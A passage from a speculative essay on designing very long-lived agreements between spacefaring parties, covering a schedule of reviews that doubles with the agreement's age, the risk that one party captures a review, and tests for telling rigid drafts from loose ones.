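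The parties should therefore hold most reviews early. They could hold the first after 100 years, while everyone is still close together, and another each time the agreement's age doubles. They would then hold 14 reviews in the first million years and 27 in the first ten billion. There would be a 97% chance that nobody captured any of the 27. If someone discovered a mistake when the agreement was 1,000 years old, the next review would come within another 1,000 years.

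The drawback is that a discovery made after a billion years might have to wait nearly another billion years for the next review. Each party could be allowed to call a few extra reviews when something unexpected happened, such as the appearance of a new kind of mind. With two parties and ten extra reviews each, the added risk of capture would be about 2%. Without a limit, a party could keep calling reviews until it captured one.

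The risk is unlikely to be the same at every review. Capturing a review is much easier for a party that is far stronger than the rest, so most of the danger may fall in a few periods of imbalance. During such a period, the first review could be fatal. A threatened party should be able to postpone a review, but only for a limited time, because those who benefit from a mistake would want to postpone its correction forever.

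### Telling a rigid draft from a loose one

Negotiators could test a draft by applying its rules to a moral change that has already happened. In 1700, the leading European powers permitted slavery in their colonies. Suppose they had adopted the draft with that permission written into it. The draft is too rigid if its amendment rules would never have let abolitionists remove the permission, or would have required the slave owners' consent. The negotiators could then test the opposite case, in which the draft bans slavery and a rich minority wants to repeal the ban. The draft is too loose if the minority could succeed by buying votes or waiting for an expiry date.

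They could also work out how long it would take to free the last settlement from a clause that every party had come to regret. Across a galaxy, a delay of 150,000 years may be unavoidable. If the last settlement could never be freed, the clause should be one of the few that the parties deliberately made impossible to amend.

Negotiators can test whether an agreement is too loose by imagining that one party becomes ten times stronger than the others the day after departure. They would list what that party could gain by breaking its promises, refusing to renew the terms or demanding a review. If it would gain more from any of these than from keeping the agreement, something already inside its territory has to be able to stop it. The negotiators should look hardest at promises that a party has to keep only after the other side has kept its own.

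Each party could also ask whether it would sign the draft without knowing which side it would be on. If not, the terms probably reflect bargaining power, and making them permanent would be hard to justify to anyone born on the losing side.

A clause can define its terms too rigidly and still be enforced too loosely. For example, a torture ban might define torture by listing patterns of activity in human nerve cells, and rely on a distant capital to punish violations. Negotiators therefore have to test a clause's definitions and enforcement separately.
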